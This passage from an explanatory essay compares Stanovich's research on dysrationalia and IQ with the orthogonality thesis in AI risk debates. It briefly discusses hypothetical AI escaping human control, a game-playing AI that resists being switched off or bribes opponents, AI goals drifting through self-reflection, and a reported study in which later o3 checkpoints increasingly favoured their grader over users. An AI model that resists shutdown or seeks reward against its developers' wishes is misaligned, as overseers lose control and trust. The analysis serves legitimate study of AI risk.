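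Instead he wants people to look at the components. Probabilistic reasoning, scientific reasoning and the avoidance of belief bias have the highest correlations with cognitive ability (.45 to .55). The correlations are lower for framing, anchoring, overconfidence and the evaluation of informal arguments (.25 to .35), and "fairly low" for inconsistent preferences and temporal discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer the wait for it. He calls only myside bias totally uncorrelated. When researchers estimate latent factors for probabilistic reasoning alone, he says, the correlation is about .50 to .60, so Burgoyne's .54 is what he would expect for that component.

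All this is a good reason not to treat .695 as the correlation between intelligence and a trait called rationality, but the number is still meaningful. A total can be useful even when no single trait lies behind it, as with the measures of quality of life that economists build from separate components. Here, the total shows that people who score high on ability tests clearly tend to do better across a broad range of rational-thinking skills. But the exact correlation depends on the choice of components. More subtests on probability would probably raise it, and more on temporal discounting would probably lower it.

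The reply therefore narrows Stanovich's original claim. In Scientific American, he had presented dysrationalia as a sign of "a large domain of cognitive life" that intelligence tests fail to assess. Yet the tests predict several major parts of that domain fairly well. He can still claim that they predict some skills poorly and myside bias not at all, which is important if it holds up. But Ritchie could accept most of that without retracting anything in his review.

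The reply also creates a problem for the three-part model. If some people were generally more inclined to question their first answer, that inclination should improve their results on many tasks and produce at least a modest common factor. The weak factor that Erceg and colleagues found, which was linked to open-minded thinking, may reflect this inclination. But if the components are unrelated, as Stanovich insists, the reflective mind can explain less about them as a group.

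### What the correlations mean for someone with an IQ of 130

A woman with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the average. If rationality scores use the same scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and the two scores are jointly normal, her expected rationality score is 100 + 30*r*, where *r* is the correlation between the two scores. The rationality scores of people with her IQ have a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − *r*²). If *r* is .54, these people average 116 with a standard deviation of 12.6. A score of 100 is then 1.28 standard deviations below their average, and about 10% of them score lower.

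| Correlation with intelligence | Expected rationality score | Chance of a score below 100 | Chance of a score below 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .30 (a typical single task) | 109 | 26% | 66% |
| .54 (latent factors, Burgoyne and colleagues) | 116 | 10% | 46% |
| .695 (CART total) | 121 | 3% | 29% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The correlations of .30 and .695 are between observed scores, which contain measurement error, whereas .54 is an estimate for traits without that error, so the correlation between observed scores in Burgoyne's study would be lower. The tests also cover different skills, and a bell curve only roughly describes answers to a single problem, because each answer is either right or wrong.

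How common dysrationalia is among people with high IQs also depends on how it is defined. If it means below-average rationality, the CART's correlation with IQ implies that only 3% of people with an IQ of 130 have it. If it means rationality at least 15 points below one's IQ, which is closer to how researchers once defined dyslexia, 29% do. But much of that gap needs no special explanation, because people chosen for an extreme score on one test usually get a less extreme score on another. Even on a second IQ test that correlated .80 with the first, 16% of people with an IQ of 130 would score at least 15 points lower.

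## What dysrationalia can show about AI and the orthogonality thesis

Even if rationality correlates with IQ as strongly as the CART suggests, a few very intelligent people reason worse than average. They may seem to show that a very capable AI system could also have poor judgement, or goals that its makers would hate. Philosophers of AI already called the idea about goals the orthogonality thesis, and they did not get it from psychology.

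### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, on the other. The axes are orthogonal, or at right angles, and the thesis is that almost every point on the graph represents a possible agent. An AI could be brilliant and want only to count grains of sand, calculate the digits of pi or make paperclips. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build a machine with a goal this simple than one with human values.

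Bostrom allowed some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also considered the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is morally right and want to do it. The objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone, but Bostrom did not rely on Hume. He argued that an agent might have some other desire strong enough to outweigh its moral beliefs, or might plan very well and still lack whatever faculty reveals moral truths.

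A year later Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version: highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not impossibly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. In one of his arguments, someone connects an "oracle", an AI that accurately answers questions about the world, to a less intelligent system with an odd goal. The system can use the oracle to predict the results of each possible action, then choose the action that best serves its goal. Together they form a highly intelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who thinks this combination is impossible has to explain why nobody could build an oracle or use one in this way. The argument is strong, though it assumes that a machine can predict consequences without caring about them.

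Armstrong also notes that scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Einstein to the vindictive Newton and to Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber. He treats these examples only as a hint that intelligence has little effect on ethics. They show clever people with different values, whereas dysrationalia concerns clever people who reason badly.

### Who cites Stanovich about AI

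Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong cites Stanovich in these papers, and the writers who bring him into discussions of AI draw other conclusions. One is John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto. In *Ep. 42 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis Intelligence, Rationality, and Wisdom*, part of a lecture series about people, he agrees with Stanovich that intelligence is not enough for rationality. He then asks what predicts whether someone will learn to notice and counter biases, and he treats the enjoyment of thinking hard as an important factor.

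In *What AI Can Never Be*, Vervaeke (2025) applies the distinction between intelligence, rationality and wisdom to machines. He accepts that language models show some general intelligence but argues that they lack a body, do not care about anything and cannot take part in the world as people do. He mentions Stanovich, but research on dysrationalia did not study embodiment, caring or participation in the world. Vervaeke's claim is also about what current AI lacks, while the orthogonality thesis is about which goals a highly capable system could have.

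People worried about AI also bring up Stanovich in online arguments about humans, such as whether their own community overrates IQ. One commenter noticed an obstacle to applying his work to machines. AI researchers often define intelligence as acting optimally, which is the kind of broad definition Stanovich rejects.

### Different meanings of "intelligence"

Bostrom defines intelligence broadly, as something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Armstrong would have preferred to call this efficiency. In Stanovich's view, a high IQ does not guarantee instrumental rationality. Bostrom's definition also includes much of epistemic rationality, since good predictions require beliefs that fit the evidence.

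Suppose two investors both have an IQ of 130 and want a comfortable retirement. One saves steadily. The other overestimates his skill and loses money by trading too often. Stanovich (2018), in *How to Think Rationally about World Problems*, cites evidence that overconfidence reduces the earnings of professional traders. He would call the two investors equally intelligent but not equally rational. In Bostrom's sense, the overconfident investor is less intelligent, at least about money, but has the same goal. He is therefore not an example of high intelligence combined with an unusual goal.

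Bostrom says that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational in every domain. A system could therefore be highly intelligent in his sense and still have a blind spot like the investor's. But that blind spot would be a case of uneven skill, which is different from having strange goals.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct it as an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that such an AI might destroy humanity. In their view, the claim about control in the first premise requires general intelligence, the flexible human kind, which includes the ability to step back from a task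 and ask whether it is worth doing. The second premise is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. If the premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion does not follow.

Müller and Cannon use the example of a vastly improved Go program. Today's Go programs deal only with the board and are not dangerous. To become dangerous, a program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. They ask why a program that can think about all that could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

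Perhaps it could, but it might understand a consideration without being moved by it. A fraudster usually knows that his victims will suffer. An AI might likewise predict human suffering accurately and give it no weight. Müller and Cannon anticipate this reply and object that the possibility of moral insight without moral motivation needs its own defence. They are right that people who argue for AI risk need to defend it, since humans sometimes change their goals after thinking about them. But Bostrom's argument requires only that reflection could leave an AI's goals unchanged, and Müller and Cannon's example does not rule this out.

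| Whose sense | What "intelligence" means | What can vary separately |
|---|---|---|
| Stanovich | What IQ-type tests measure | How well people form beliefs and choose actions |
| Bostrom | Skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning | Final goals |
| Müller and Cannon, "general" | Flexible, human-like thinking that includes reflection on goals | Goals, but perhaps not freely |

### Poor judgement and different goals

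A harmful decision can come from poor judgement or from a harmful goal. A father who refuses to have his child vaccinated because he believes a false rumour wants to protect his child, as other parents do. A man who knowingly sells fake vaccines has a different goal, and he may reason very well about how to achieve it. Only the father might have dysrationalia. The difference is important for AI because better reasoning would help the father protect his child but would make the fraudster more dangerous.

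Stanovich comes closest to the orthogonality thesis in his 2018 paper. He borrows a thought experiment from Jonathan Baron in which everyone takes a harmless pill at bedtime and wakes up with room for one more item in working memory. Stanovich predicts that people would keep using the same useless medical treatments and making the same bad financial decisions, but faster.

Nobody has run this experiment. Under Stanovich's own model, his prediction seems too gloomy, since extra capacity should help people who already stop to think. In the same paper, he accepts that rising intelligence may have helped reduce violence, poverty and hunger over the past century, although he thinks increases in rationality could explain the progress equally well. In his thought experiment, people who take the pill keep their old goals and still pursue them badly, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maker pursues its goal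 extremely well.

Robert Sternberg had asked why so many serious problems remain when IQ scores have risen by 30 points in a century. Stanovich answers in the paper that some of these problems are conflicts of values. People disagree about how much inequality to tolerate, or how much economic growth to give up for cleaner air, and making everyone more intelligent, rational or wise would not make them agree. He writes that a conservative who thinks perfectly rational people would all be Republicans is showing myside bias, and so is a liberal who expects them all to be Democrats.

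This resembles the orthogonality thesis, because equally capable people can want different things. But the range of goals is far narrower than the thesis allows. Both sides of the argument about pollution want clean air and prosperity, and they differ over how much of one to give up for the other. The independence of goals from rationality is also partly a matter of definition, because rationality in Stanovich's sense does not include judging goals. He cites research in which greater knowledge and reflectiveness failed to resolve such disagreements, but it is about human politics and can't show how far a machine's goals might differ from ours.

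### What is possible and what is common

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how common they are. One highly intelligent agent with a terrible goal would prove that the combination can exist, even if almost all intelligent agents were kind. So it makes no difference to the thesis whether the human correlation between intelligence and rationality is .3 or .7.

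People sometimes cite correlations between intelligence and behaviour in humans as evidence against the orthogonality thesis. *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, a newsletter article about data on 20,000 Finns, says that IQ is one of the strongest predictors of criminal behaviour and that people with lower IQs are more likely to offend. In one online debate, a commenter argued that researchers who believe the thesis about AI should explain why it apparently fails for humans. Another replied that big rockets also tend to be safer than small ones, but nobody should build one a hundred times bigger than a Saturn V and trust it to be safe. The first commenter answered that big rockets are probably safer because engineers spend more on testing them, and that nobody tests clever brains more thoroughly than other brains.

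The rocket analogy is a good warning against extrapolating far beyond the evidence, but the request for an explanation is fair. The link between IQ and crime may have more to do with judgement than with goals. A burglar and an accountant may both want money, but the accountant may be better at foreseeing the consequences of burglary and has easier ways of earning a living. Humans also share an evolutionary history and are brought up by other humans, so even if intelligence did make people kinder, the cause might be something that machines lack. The same caution applies to citing dysrationalia in support of the thesis, since that evidence also comes from humans.

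How much to worry about AI still depends on how likely it is to have harmful goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates three claims that people often confuse: that an intelligent AI could have almost any goal, that there is a substantial chance its goal would be harmful, and that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, which would make a harmful goal nearly certain. In a poll on what the orthogonality thesis implies, 14 of 16 respondents chose little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. Both polls were very small, and a comment posted during the second may have influenced the answers, but the confusion is understandable because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

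The post is right that the possibility of harmful goals does not make them likely. Programmers do not pick goals at random, and most of them want an AI that people would find acceptable. Several commenters replied that the thesis was only one part of the case for AI risk. Another part is Bostrom's claim that agents with very different final goals would all have reason to gather resources and protect themselves. Human test scores have very little bearing on whether programmers will succeed in giving AI the goals they intend, which is an engineering question.

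The weak claim is still worth making, because people seem to assume the opposite. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports a systematic tendency to infer moral qualities, including moral motivation, from intelligence. Dysrationalia is a familiar case in which one good quality does not guarantee another, so it may help correct this habit as an analogy, though it is not evidence about AI.

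### Goals that change

The most direct use of Stanovich in the debate about AI draws on a different part of his work, the discussion in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) of how people judge their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette, wish he did not want it, and then ask whether he endorses that wish. The philosophers Tubert and Tiehen (2024) apply this idea to AI in *Existentialist risk and value misalignment*. As Stanovich summarises their argument in the Beautiful Minds interview, if human-like intelligence requires the ability to judge one's own goals, a human-like AI could make choices that transform its deepest values, and the new values might conflict with the original ones.

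Stanovich concludes that such an AI "will necessarily entail value misalignment", but the argument supports a weaker conclusion. An AI that can change its values may examine them and keep them. Bostrom gives a reason to expect this. An agent that gives up a final goal becomes less likely to achieve it, so the change is usually a mistake by the standard of its present goals. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that wants to become more compassionate. Stanovich's argument also doesn't cover AI that is highly capable without being human-like. Where the argument does apply, it complicates the hope that an AI would correct a bad goal by reflecting on it, because reflection could also lead the AI to abandon a good one.

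### Tests of AI models

Researchers can test the judgement of AI systems directly, without inferring it from evidence about people. Bini and colleagues (January 2026) compared language models on two kinds of task. More advanced models gave more rational answers on belief tasks, which concern what is true or probable, and more humanlike answers on preference tasks, which concern what to choose.

This looks similar to Stanovich's figures for people, in which cognitive ability is much more closely related to probabilistic reasoning than to consistent preferences. The causes may be quite different, though, because language models learn from human writing and could pick up human preferences from it. A human-like preference also isn't always an error, since someone who takes $400 for certain over an even chance of $1,000 may simply dislike risk. The models in the study also predate the current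 ones.

Judging research proposals is harder because there is no formula for the right answer. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

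With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of runs. Even the best result in August was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the results don't show that judgement is getting worse. They also give no sign that the newer models have improved, and all the scores are well below the human estimate. The reason might be missing knowledge of the field, which in Stanovich's terms is a gap in mindware, or a failure to use what the models know, and the scores alone can't show which.

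Neither study measured goals. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.
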